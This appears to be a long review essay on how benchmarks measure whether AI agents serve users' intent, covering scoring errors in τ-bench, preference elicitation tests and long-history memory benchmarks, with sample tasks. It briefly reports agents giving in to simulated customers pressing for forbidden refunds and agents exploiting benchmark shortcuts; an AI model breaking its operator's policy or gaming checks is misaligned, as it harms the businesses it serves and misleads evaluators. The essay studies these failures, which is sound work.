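Many of the task corrections in τ³-bench came from outside Sierra, especially from Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified project, and Anthropic contributed several. Future AGI's *tau bench explained* reports more than 75 task fixes in total. These changes removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, fixed impossible constraints and added missing fallback behaviours. The 2024 version is still available, with a warning that its tasks are out of date, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

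Some errors may remain. Chen reports that Gao and Zhou audited 300 completed retail runs from τ³-bench and found that the reward did not match the recorded actions in 24 of them.

Sierra's announcement doesn't compare the same agents on the old and corrected tasks, so it doesn't show whether their ranking changed. Other cases show that scoring errors can change a ranking. In Chen's original results, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 98.0% and Qwen3.7-Plus 97.7%, a difference too small to establish a leader. After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 73.1%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell to third, 8.8 points behind it. Qwen3.8-Max was second, but too close to Qwen3.7-Plus for the order of the top two to be certain.

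Small errors can change agents' rankings when many agents have similar scores. In SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well agents repair software, some incorrect repairs passed because the automatic tests were incomplete. According to earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues, this raised agents' scores by about 2% but put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard entries in the wrong position.

### How scoring errors affect claims about users

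A faulty check can also leave the ranking intact and still mislead people about how often an agent serves its users. Suppose the agent serves a share s of them. If the check wrongly fails a share a of the good outcomes and wrongly passes a share b of the bad ones, the agent's expected score is

score = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b.

If two agents serve 70% and 60% of users, and a check wrongly fails 20% of good outcomes and passes 10% of bad ones, the agents will score 59% and 52%. A company choosing between them would still pick the better one, but it would underestimate the share of customers that agent serves by 11 percentage points. The ranking stays correct as long as both agents have the same error rates and the two rates add up to less than 100%. Chen's scoring error didn't meet those conditions, since correcting it lowered one agent's score by 24 points and another's by almost 34.

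For measuring whether users get what they want, wrongly passing an agent is a more serious error than wrongly failing it. A wrong failure understates the agent's performance, but developers who investigate it will find that the user was satisfied. They have little reason to investigate a pass, so they are likely to miss cases where the agent did not serve the user.

To pass the nine airline tasks whose answers contradict the policy, an agent had to break the rules it had been given and give the customer something the airline forbids. Removing these tasks makes the test fairer to agents, but it also removes cases in which the score happened to reward giving customers what they wanted.

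Even correctly scored failures can affect the user very differently. Of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, they picked 13 in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5 on the airline test, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An agent scores zero whether the customer talks it into a forbidden refund, getting what they wanted at the company's expense, or it cancels the wrong flight, leaving the customer worse off than before.

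### The case for automatic checks

Comparing databases measures an agent's decisions objectively while letting the conversation vary. Human judges are less consistent. Even the two teams that carefully examined the 50 airline tasks disagreed about nine of them.

The comparison also focuses on the actions that matter most to customers, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. In the runs *SABER* analysed, each additional deviation from the expected number of such actions reduced the odds of success on the airline tasks by 55% to 92%, depending on the model. Part of that relationship is built into the scoring, because these are the actions that change the database.

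Automatic checks are also easier to correct than human ratings. Once Chen had found the error, a program could rescore all 4,320 conversations without running the agents again. If a human rater had been too generous, someone else would have had to reread the conversations and might have made other mistakes.

An automatic check repeats its errors in every run, so rerunning the test won't reveal them. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want evaluators to read transcripts as well as report scores. They argue that better-designed benchmarks wouldn't make this unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. One objection is that nobody can read so many transcripts without help from language models, which also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one kind of behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. Their results only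 partly support this, since GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones.

An easier precaution in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist is to publish a trivial agent's score beside those of real agents. On the original airline tasks, readers would have seen that an agent that does nothing scored 38%, above GPT-4o's 35.2%.

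## Tests of finding out what the user has not said

Mei Davis, a simulated customer in τ-bench, says at the start that she wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. Other tests leave something important out of the user's first message, or have the user change the request later, so the agent has to ask, infer or adjust. The agent has no record of earlier sessions, so it can learn what the user left out or changed only from the conversation.

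### UserBench: planning a trip from hints

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on travel planning. Each simulated user needs some mix of flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants, and has two to four preferences about each. The first message gives the basic facts of the trip and asks for the cheapest options that suit the user, but mentions none of these preferences. Users hint at their preferences instead of stating them directly. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might say that they keep a tight schedule and like to minimise transit time.

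At each turn the agent can search, write to the user or choose an option. A search for flights returns three that satisfy every preference, ten that violate at least one, and five that are irrelevant or absurd, such as a flight lasting 1,000 hours. The simulated user, played by GPT-4o, replies according to the kind of message the agent sends:

- If the agent asks a specific question about a preference on the hidden list, the user gives a hint.
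- If the question is specific but the list has nothing on that subject, the user claims to have no preference.
- If the question is general, such as whether the user has any preferences for the car, the user calls it too vague.
- If the agent goes three turns without finding a preference, the user volunteers one.

In one conversation, a user is going from Los Angeles to New York on business and has four preferences for each of the flight, the car and the restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4 runs its searches and asks about connections, airlines, amenities and luggage in a single message. The user answers only the first question, saying a connecting flight is fine. Claude asks about airlines, luggage and amenities together again, and the user calls this too vague. It then asks about luggage alone, on which the user has no preference, and about airlines alone, to which the user says they always feel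 well looked after on United. When Claude asks whether the user would pay more for a shorter journey, the user says they get restless during long layovers. Claude then picks the best flight on the list.

By that point the user had revealed only three of the four flight preferences, so an agent can get full marks without finding them all. The question about airlines failed twice when the agent asked it along with others, and succeeded when asked alone, although most people would probably have answered it the first time. UserBench therefore partly measures whether an agent asks one thing at a time.

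For each part of the trip, the agent scores 1 for choosing the cheapest suitable option, 0.8 for either of the other suitable options and 0 for anything else. These scores are then averaged. An agent that chooses the cheapest suitable flight, a suitable but more expensive car and an unsuitable restaurant would score (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.6.

GPT-4o had the highest average score of the 11 models, 0.33. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the largest share of preferences, 34.3%, but scored slightly lower, at 0.31. It uncovered 26.3% by asking, and the user volunteered the other 7.9%. When Qian and colleagues let agents name several options and counted the best one, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, while the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27.3% to 15.1%. Its score rose because it had more guesses, so the score is weak evidence of understanding unless it is reported with the share of preferences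 uncovered.

All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. *UserRL* (2025) has since made the travel task one of eight environments for training agents, and *EAU* (2026) still uses that collection as a test, so a newer agent's high score may partly reflect training on similar tasks.

### AppWorld-UL: gaps that only the user can fill

In UserBench the agent knows from the start that it has to draw out preferences. In *AppWorld-UL*, by Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), it often has to notice for itself that something is missing. The benchmark has 516 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Amazon and Spotify. The team took tasks that an agent could complete alone and changed them by hand, at about six hours each, to create three reasons for contacting the user:

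- **Underspecified goals.** The user wants to email a saved note about workouts to a friend, but there are two such notes.
- **Infeasible goals.** The user asks the agent to forward an announcement to an address that doesn't exist.
- **Goals that need confirmation.** The user wants to approve an action if some condition holds, such as a payment that doesn't match the price of an order.

There are 102 tasks of each kind, and another 210 combine two or three. In one of the combined tasks, the user asks the agent to return a recent Amazon order and to check before returning anything gift-wrapped. The account has several recent orders, so the agent has to ask which one. The user asks to return everything in the last 32 orders, then corrects the number to four when the agent points out that the account has fewer than 32. When the agent checks about the two gift-wrapped products, the user decides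 to keep the socks for a friend and return the ukulele.

The simulated user has a list of questions and answers for each task. It matches the agent's question to one on the list, then gives the listed answer in its own words. It must not add anything the agent didn't ask for. If nothing on the list matches, it tells the agent to decide for itself or ask something else.

A program checks the final state of the apps and whether the agent asked every necessary question. The task completion score is the share of tasks that pass both checks. Scenario completion is stricter, because each scenario has several versions with different details and the agent must complete them all. The two best agents, both of which worked by writing code, scored as follows:

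| Kind of task | Claude Opus 4.7, tasks | Claude Opus 4.7, scenarios | GPT-5.5, tasks | GPT-5.5, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 50.0% | 23.5% | 38.2% | 17.6% |
| Infeasible | 61.8% | 44.1% | 61.8% | 44.1% |
| Confirmation | 60.8% | 41.2% | 58.8% | 35.3% |
| Combined | 35.7% | 21.3% | 25.7% | 10.6% |
| All | 48.6% | 30.2% | 41.8% | 23.5% |

The team gave GPT-5.5 all the hidden answers in advance to measure how much of the difficulty came from dealing with the user. Its task completion rose from 41.8% to 78.1%, close to the 85.3% on the original tasks. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect, because an agent that already had the answers no longer had to pass the check on its questions. When the user refused to answer anything, completion fell to 12.8%, though it was higher on the underspecified tasks, at 24.5%, presumably because an agent choosing between two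 notes will sometimes guess correctly.

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues describe five common types of failure:

- The agent doesn't notice the problem and carries on.
- It notices but makes up the missing information.
- It asks a question too unclear for the user to help.
- It gets a good answer and then forgets part of the original request.
- It asks several questions at once and matches the answers to the wrong ones.

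Only the first three are about finding out what the user wants. In the other two, the user has already given the information and the agent misuses it.

The team also checked the simulated user. They read 312 of its replies, all from tasks with a single kind of interaction, and judged 4 of them wrong (1.3%). They judged each reply against what a person with the same list of answers would say, so the check shows that the simulated user keeps to its list but doesn't show that real users have such a list in mind. The team then ran GPT-5.5 as the agent with three different models playing the user. It completed 39.2% of tasks with GPT-4.1, 44.5% with GPT-5 and 41.8% with GPT-5.5. This range of about five points is small compared with the effect of the hidden answers, but it is larger than the gap between GPT-5.5 and the best open model, GLM 5.1, which scored 38.9%. Agents that close together need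 to be tested with the same simulated user for a fair comparison.

### Requests that change during the conversation

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, study users who change their request during a conversation. They take an existing test question with a known answer, make it the user's final request, and write a conversation that leads up to it. The user can reveal a detail (they are vegan), revise one (Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch tasks (from finding a restaurant to booking it). Because the conversation always ends at the original question, the original automatic check still works.

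With two changes of each type, GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on searches and from 86% to 80% on software repair. Switching tasks lowered the mathematics score most, to 87.5% with two switches alone, compared with 96.0% for two reveals and 97.0% for two revisions. Three other models scored zero on software repair, though misunderstanding the user may not explain every failure. GPT-5.1, for example, often ran out of the 100 tool calls allowed per turn.

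*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations where users replace some wishes and withdraw others. The average score was 0.778 when the model received the final request in one message, but 0.469 when the request changed over many turns. The length of the conversation explains little of this drop, since the average was still 0.734 in conversations of the same length where the user gave the whole request first and then kept confirming that nothing had changed.

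Eight models fully completed between 58% and 64% of tasks when users made a single clear request, but between 18% and 26% at the hardest level. That level is a stress test in which users could replace each wish up to five times, and such conversations averaged 37 turns in the team's calibration runs. This is probably far more indecision than most agents encounter.

Models can also fail at a task after being told what the user wants. Zhang, Cao and colleagues gave a model the correct final list of wishes alongside the old conversation, and its average score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below 0.778. When Tack and colleagues restated the current request to GPT-5.5 at every turn, its score on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored on a single request.

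In both tests, a script determines what the user says next, so an agent gains little by asking good questions. The user also announces every change. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) removes both simplifications. Its simulated users start with a faulty request, for example one that omits a detail or rests on a false belief, and may later change their minds without saying so in full. The agent's questions can also prompt a change, as when a user who is asked about colour realises they would prefer blue.

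The team applied this to the retail tasks of τ²-bench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent. The agent succeeded in 49.9% of tasks without asking questions and in 67.6% with a simple method of asking. On a simulated shopping site, success rose only from 52.5% to 54.8%, and more of the successes came from inferring what the user wanted than from getting the user to state all of it.

They also looked for these problems in 16,596 real sessions from a deployed agent platform. Among the sessions on which two automatic judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between the request and the user's intent. This suggests such mismatches are common on that platform, although the judges had to rely on the platform's record of what each user intended.

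### The cost of a question

An agent could do well on many of these tests by asking about everything, which would annoy a real user. UserBench doesn't penalise questions, although it limits the conversation to 20 turns. AppWorld-UL penalises an agent for missing a necessary question but not for asking an unnecessary one, because its designers couldn't list every question that might be reasonable. About 40% of Claude Opus 4.7's questions in AppWorld-UL matched nothing on the user's list, and these didn't lower its score.

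Zhang, Chao and colleagues give each simulated user a limited amount of patience, which falls with every question and falls further when the agent proposes something the user rejects:

patience left = patience before − cost of the agent's action.

Once the agent can no longer ask questions, it has to act on what it knows. Such a limit reflects how people behave better than a small deduction from the final score does, since an impatient user stops answering.

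In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) judge an agent's questions by the effort needed to answer them. They make precise tasks vague, let the agent question a simulated user who knows the precise version, and report three scores. Productivity measures how well the agent did the task. Proactivity is the share of sessions in which it required little effort from the user. Among sessions with at least one question, personalisation is the share in which the agent followed the user's preferred way of interacting, such as asking questions only at the beginning.

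A question takes low effort if the precise version of the task contains the answer, medium effort if the user has to think and then say they don't know, and high effort if the user would have to look something up or inspect the code. In training, the agent loses 0.1 reward for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one, so one high-effort question cancels half the reward for a perfect result. A session also counts as high-effort if the agent asks nothing and gets a vague task wrong.

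On a task of finding the code responsible for a software fault, GPT-5 scored 55.8 for productivity, 36.6 for proactivity and 13.0 for personalisation. A smaller model trained on all three scored 56.3, 75.6 and 89.3. The same model trained on productivity alone scored 56.8 for productivity, but only 42.5 for proactivity and 57.4 for personalisation. A test that reported only task success would have shown almost no difference between the three agents.

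The effort ratings are less reliable than the task scores because the simulated user gives them. When different models played the user, the trained agent's productivity score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, but its proactivity score ranged from 74.9 to 89.5.

Sun and colleagues then asked 33 people with programming experience to use the agents. Participants said the trained agent asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions, and often complained that GPT-5 asked too few. But the trained agent asked more high-effort questions than the others, despite its training, and some participants found its questions excessive or generic. Overall, participants rated the trained agent 3.75 and GPT-5 3.79. GPT-5 solved more of the problems (85% against 71%), so the trained agent's better questions may have made up for its weaker programming.

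### Whether users have a complete list of wishes

Most of these tests assume that the user has a complete list of wishes and reports them accurately when asked. This is reasonable for many of the gaps in AppWorld-UL, since someone who wants to email a note to a friend usually knows which note they mean. The benchmark also allows for some inaccurate answers, such as the 32 orders, although the correction is on the list too.

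Assuming that users' preferences are fixed before the conversation is less reasonable for travel. In another UserBench conversation, Qwen3-32B describes three hotels, and the user remarks that a rating of around 7 balances quality and price well. After hearing about the rooms, the user likes the flexibility of a double room at one of the hotels. This sounds like someone forming preferences on seeing the options, but each time the agent received credit for uncovering an item on the hidden list, which would have been the same if the agent had described different hotels.

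Real people often don't know how much a sea view is worth to them until they see one for forty euros more. If an agent asks too early, they may give an answer that they abandon once they see the prices. A good agent might show them three contrasting hotels before asking anything. UserBench gives no credit for helping a user discover a preference that isn't on its list, because the simulated user replies that it has no preference on the matter. An agent that tried would use up turns and might recommend a hotel that the scoring counts as wrong.

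In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, the agent's question can cause the user's wish to change, which is closer to the situation of someone still working out what they want. But a program picks the new wish from alternatives that the designers have already checked, so there is always one correct answer. The people in Sun and colleagues' study also knew more about the desired result than someone still working it out, because they could see the full description of the problem and a correct solution.

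A fixed list also prevents a test from detecting an agent that influences what people want. If an agent shows an expensive hotel first so that the next one seems cheap, a real traveller may choose differently and still be satisfied. A simulated traveller with a fixed list will want the same hotel whatever the order, so the test can't distinguish an agent that discovers preferences from one that creates them.

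## Tests of remembering and updating preferences over long histories

An assistant with a record of earlier conversations can sometimes serve a user's intent without asking anything. Suppose the traveller who never flies before nine mentioned this in March, and in September she asks for a flight to Lisbon. To choose well, the assistant has to identify the preference, which a user may reveal only by turning down flights, and remember it through months of talk about other things. It also has to notice if her life has changed since, for example because she now needs to be home when school ends. Then it has to apply what it knows, even though she didn't mention departure times when she asked for the flight.

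Tests of this ability give a model a long record of conversations and a new request, then score its reply, whereas other tests score an agent's actions. A poor reply can come from a failure at any of the four steps, and the test's design determines whether the failed step can be identified.

### PrefEval and PersonaMem

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which pairs each of 1,000 preferences with a request that a generic answer would probably get wrong for that user. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. Each preference appears in three forms, which makes 3,000 test cases. In one, the user states it outright; in another, the user reveals it by accepting or rejecting suggestions; and in the third, the user mentions it in a conversation about something else. Up to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words)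 of unrelated chat then separate the preference from the request. The model either writes a reply, which another model checks for violations, or picks one of four options.

Models can remember a preference but fail to apply it unless reminded. With ten turns between the preference and a request for restaurant tips, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the preference 7% of the time and OpenAI's o1-preview 50%. Adding a sentence that reminded the models to consider the user's preferences raised those figures to 91% and 98%. After 300 turns, o1-preview still reached 98% with the reminder, but Gemini reached only 5%, so by then it also had trouble retrieving the preference.

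Models had less difficulty with changes of mind that the user stated. When a user expressed one preference and later a conflicting one, models followed the later one more often than when it was the only preference in the conversation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models attend more to preferences in general when the user states several.

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonaMem, a benchmark that follows 20 invented people through more than 180 histories of up to 60 sessions each. Their preferences change along the way, as when someone who liked pizza discovers a gluten allergy. The model chooses among four replies, and the wrong ones use outdated or irrelevant information. The best models scored about 52%, compared with 25% for guessing.

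On average, the 15 models were evidently better at knowing the history of a preference than at acting on it. They scored 72% when they had to recall why a preference had changed and 62% when they had to trace how it had changed. They scored only 43% on recommendations that fit the current preference, and 36% when they had to apply a preference to a new area of life.

Newer models have some of the same weaknesses. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), users reveal most of their preferences indirectly. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) used the same invented users to compare the preferences models recall with those they apply. Models often recalled a preference without applying it in the reply, especially on health and emotional matters. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), preference following fell as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, most sharply for the GPT-5 series.

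### Changes that the user doesn't announce

People rarely tell an assistant that an old preference has lapsed. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says that they have stopped cycling. The test has 400 such cases and asks about each in three ways:

- A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work, tests whether the model has noticed the change.
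- A request built on the old situation, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day", tests whether the model challenges the false premise.
- An ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week, tests whether the model applies the change unprompted.

The best model answered 55.2% of all the questions correctly, and Chao and colleagues found that models often retrieved the newer information without acting on it. In many of these cases, the user's circumstances have changed more than their tastes. The cyclist with a broken leg may still love cycling and want to resume in the spring, so deleting the preference would also be a mistake.

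### How HorizonBench writes six months of conversation

A real chat log doesn't record when or why a preference changed. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) therefore first specify what an invented user wants at every point over six months, then have a language model write conversations to match.

The generator stores each user's profile, acquaintances, life events and preferences, with links between preferences that affect each other, such as diet and choice of restaurant. It produces a history in these steps:

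1. It picks an occasion for each conversation, such as rehearsing for a debate.
2. It gives each life event a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. If there is a change, it selects two to five linked preferences, and a language model invents an event together with a clearly different new value for each preference.
3. It writes a short conversation in which the user mentions the event but not the new preferences.
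4. It writes the later conversations from the updated preferences, which the user may or may not express.
5. Once a user has gone 30 days without expressing a preference, it can steer a conversation to a point where the best reply depends on that preference. That point becomes a candidate question.

One question concerns a restaurant owner in Philadelphia. After a break-up in September, she tells the assistant that she likes its stories and imagery. By late November, after events including a fire at the restaurant and a national heritage award, her preference in the generator's record has changed from stories to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The five possible replies are a story, a three-step plan, a series of reflective questions, some rapid tips and plain sympathy. The plan is the correct answer, and the story fits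 her old preference.

The finished benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 users, whose histories average 163,000 tokens. Li and colleagues kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the full history, which eliminated more than 90% of the candidates. The filter removes questions that a model could answer from the options alone, but it also lowers the scores. Random guessing would score 20%, and ten of the 25 models in the main experiment did worse, including GPT-5 at 13.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.2%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7% on a set with a looser filter, which required only three of the five models to fail. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing models on the same questions, but not for estimating how often an assistant would suit a real user.

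### Forgetting and failing to update

When a preference has changed, a wrong answer can indicate what went wrong. A model that has forgotten the old preference has no special reason to choose the reply that fits it, so about a quarter of its wrong answers should land there by chance. A model that remembers the old preference but hasn't updated it should choose that reply nearly every time. If a share *f* of wrong answers comes from failing to update, and the rest spread evenly over the four wrong options, then the share that picks the old preference is

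d = f + (1 − f)/4.

Across the 25 models, d averaged 29.2%, which makes f only about 6%. Every model's d was above 25%, but the excess came almost entirely from histories written by OpenAI's o3, where d was 38.2%. It was 25.7% for histories by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those by Gemini 3 Flash, which together account for more than half the questions. Models were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average, so most of their errors would have occurred even if no preferences had changed.

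Failures to update are easier to see when remembering is easier. d rose to 47.7% in a separate set of shorter histories, where the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, which makes f about 30%.

The best evidence comes from tests of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut each history down to the relevant conversations, leaving a median of 5,300 tokens, which made the preference much easier to find and remember. They then added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference outright.

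| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model, so the length of the history was not their main problem. With only the relevant conversations, just over half of each model's wrong answers picked the old preference, about twice the chance rate. The added sentence corrected many of these errors. An irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox made no difference to GPT-6 Astra but raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 4.6 points, so part of Gemini's smaller gain may not have come from the stated preference.

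GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply about half the time even after reading the new preference in plain words, so neither forgetting nor a missed inference explains these errors well. Some may come from replies that don't clearly reflect the intended preference. When each model read single replies and named the preference behind them, it matched the generator's record only about 82% of the time. The remaining errors look like failures to apply a preference the model had just read.

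Whether a test measures recall or updating also affects which remedies work. In PrefEval and PersonaMem, models improved when a search tool retrieved the past messages most similar to the request, because a stated preference for Mediterranean food resembles a question about dinner. In HorizonBench, every such search lowered accuracy. Even with the best one, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to about 42%. A conversation about a life event such as a fire or a promotion doesn't resemble a request for encouragement, and a standard keyword search found the relevant conversation less often than a random draw would have.

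### The 13-week study of people's preferences

The HorizonBench team surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, collecting 83,024 ratings, to decide how often the preferences of its invented users should change. At each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, on topics such as food, daily routine, risk and style of work. They also described a new experience planned for the next two weeks, then chose and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

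Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events that had happened or were under way, 17.5% met this definition (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved shifted by 3.64 points on average. The generator's 15% lies within that interval, and its rule that each new value must differ clearly from the old one reflects the size of these shifts.

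The rate depends heavily on how large a move counts as a change in preferences. With a two-point minimum, 45.7% of events changed preferences, and with a four-point minimum, 6.6% did. The calculation also doesn't subtract the movement that would have occurred without the event. People often give somewhat different answers to the same question two weeks apart, and this may account for some of the 17.5%. Participants also reported events that they had cancelled or postponed, so other researchers could use the data to compare changes with and without the event.

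The sample is narrow too. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Their events were new experiences they had planned, whereas the restaurant owner's included an unplanned fire. The 52 preferences are mostly about how people live, while her question is about how an assistant should talk to her. The study gives the generator a more realistic rate of change than a guess would, but it doesn't show which new preference a given event produces, so the generator relies on a language model for that.

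### Whether there is one correct preference

In the survey, about five out of six events left people's preferences unchanged by the team's own definition, so an assistant would usually be right to keep the old preference until it had better evidence. HorizonBench's generator invents each event to fit the change, which makes changes easier to infer than in real life, and 59% of the benchmark's questions are about changed preferences. A model could therefore score well by revising its view of users more quickly than would be wise with real people.

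Li and colleagues checked whether people could make the intended inferences. Three annotators read the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, then chose among the five possible values. The majority chose the recorded answer on 86.7% of 60 questions, and all three did on 70.0%. The 25 models averaged only 29.9% on the questions where all three annotators chose the recorded answer, so errors in the recorded answers don't explain the models' low scores. However, the annotators knew which preference was in question and had to pick a value for it. They might have been less sure if they could have answered that they couldn't infer anything from the event.

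Some cases in the other tests are more doubtful. In one example from STALE, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday. In an example from PersonaMem, a user who had switched to Mediterranean food mentions a visit to an Italian restaurant, and the correct reply includes the remark "I thought you prefer Mediterranean food now". The remark shows that the model remembers the change, but the user might find it tiresome.

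A good assistant could often find out what kind of help a real person wants by asking. The restaurant owner, for example, could say whether she wanted a plan or a pep talk. None of the five replies includes that question, so the test can't distinguish an assistant that would have asked from one that would have guessed.

### Preferences applied where they don't belong

PrefEval and PersonaMem assume that a good reply reflects the user's preferences, so a model could do well on them by applying everything it knows about a user to every request. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by having models write formal messages on a user's behalf, for example to a tax official or a bank. The model receives a profile of about 150 facts with five preferences about style, such as a humorous tone, bold formatting or the nickname "Rambo". Human annotators decided in advance which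 preferences suit each recipient. A tax official might welcome bold formatting but not jokes.

The test reports two rates:

- misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences that the model applied / all unsuitable preferences
- appropriate application rate = suitable preferences that the model applied / all suitable preferences

GPT-5.2 applied 87.3% of the suitable preferences and 41.0% of the unsuitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between the two kinds, applying 88.7% of the suitable preferences and 86.5% of the unsuitable ones. The two models would have scored almost the same on a test that measured only suitable preferences. All ten models in the study could recall every preference, so memory failures don't explain the errors.

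Telling Gemini 3 Pro to use only preferences that fit the task cut the rate at which it misapplied preferences to 12.8%, while the rate at which it applied them appropriately fell by less than four points. The model could mostly tell which preferences were unsuitable, but it didn't screen them out unless told to. In PrefEval, by contrast, models needed a reminder to use preferences at all. Training models only to pass tests like PrefEval may make misapplication worse.

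Memory systems, which store notes on a user and supply them to the model, can have a similar effect. *OP-Bench* (2026) scores how well a model avoids irrelevant, repetitive or flattering use of personal information. Adding a memory system lowered these scores by 26.2% to 61.1%, and more elaborate systems tended to score lower than simple search.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. For each question, the same model wrote one reply with access to memories about the person and one without. When the model was instructed to use memories where relevant, people preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and rated the rest about equal. When it was instructed to personalise whenever possible, they preferred the reply without memory by 49.3% to 34.6%. Preferences also varied by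 model, with people favouring Claude Opus 5's replies with memory, by 48.1% to 36.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies without it, by 59.5% to 30.7%.

The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a large difference to the reply, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. The judgments were also unstable. When ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later, they favoured the same reply only 68.0% of the time. The study also had people judge single replies, whereas field studies can follow people who use such an assistant for months.

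In comparisons where users had a clear preference, they chose the reply with memory 45.0% of the time, while a GPT-5.2 judge that could see the same memories chose it 67.2% of the time. The judge matched the user's choice in about 58% of cases, barely better than the 55% it would have achieved by always choosing the reply without memory. PrefEval's automatic judge has the easier task of deciding whether a reply violates a stated preference, and a manual check of 200 of its decisions found errors in 5%. Language models can apparently judge whether a reply fits a preference much more reliably than whether the user would have wanted that preference used.

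## Tests of acting on learned preferences

HorizonBench and similar tests score what a model writes to a user it has information about. Three benchmarks from 2026 score what an agent does for such a user, for example which dessert it orders, which route it looks up, or whether it sends a message without asking first. Each gives the agent a record of the user's past behaviour and a request that leaves out the preference the agent needs.

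### A dessert order in VitaBench 2.0

For *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 56 users of an app for food delivery, local services and travel. The app is much like the one run by Meituan, the Chinese company where several of the researchers work. They wrote a profile and about 41 preferences for each user by hand. A language model then wrote each user a matching history, with chats with an assistant and a log of searches, orders, ratings and complaints.

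An average history has 2,093 events, including 221 purchases, over 4.3 years, and the users' combined timelines span more than ten years. About 20% of the behaviour is noise, such as idle browsing, passing whims and orders placed for someone else. Each user makes 10 to 20 requests in date order. More history arrives between requests, and preferences can appear, change or lapse.

One user is a 26-year-old official in the city of Jinzhou. In the spring of her invented timeline she gave up spicy food for light Cantonese dishes, and in the summer she told the assistant how much she loves durian, a pungent fruit. On 4 September she writes that she is craving sweets. She asks for a bowl of Cantonese tong sui, a sweet soup, at room temperature, delivered to her home. The order has to meet seven conditions:

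- The item is Cantonese tong sui.
- It comes at room temperature.
- It contains durian.
- The quantity is one.
- The shop delivers in under 30 minutes.
- The shop has a rating of at least 4.3.
- The order goes to her home address.

The durian, the delivery time and the minimum rating come from her recorded preferences, not her message. Two of the 42 shops sell the same room-temperature durian soup. Gangshi, rated 5.0, charges ¥26, and Guangfu, rated 4.0, charges ¥24. Only Gangshi meets all the conditions.

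The team ran this task with three kinds of memory. With the full history in its prompt, the agent compared several highly rated shops and ordered from Gangshi. In the second, the agent kept a summary of the user's preferences and rewrote it whenever new history arrived. The summary listed the minimum rating as a firm rule, and the agent again chose Gangshi. In the third, a search tool retrieved the past records most similar to the request. These mentioned durian but not the minimum rating, so the agent ordered from Guangfu without checking its rating. The order met six of the seven conditions but scored zero.

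Passing this task doesn't necessarily show that an agent used a learned preference, because Gangshi had the highest rating of any shop the agents considered. An agent that always prefers top-rated shops would have chosen it without knowing about the 4.3 minimum. The instructions for generating the shops normally require that the correct one not have the highest rating, to avoid this problem.

The simulated user, played by GPT-4.1, isn't given the preferences either. If the agent asks about them, it gives answers like "whatever" or "you decide". This keeps it from revealing the preferences but also makes asking useless, although a real user who craved durian would probably say so if the agent offered her a choice of flavours. In UserBench, a specific question gets a hint.

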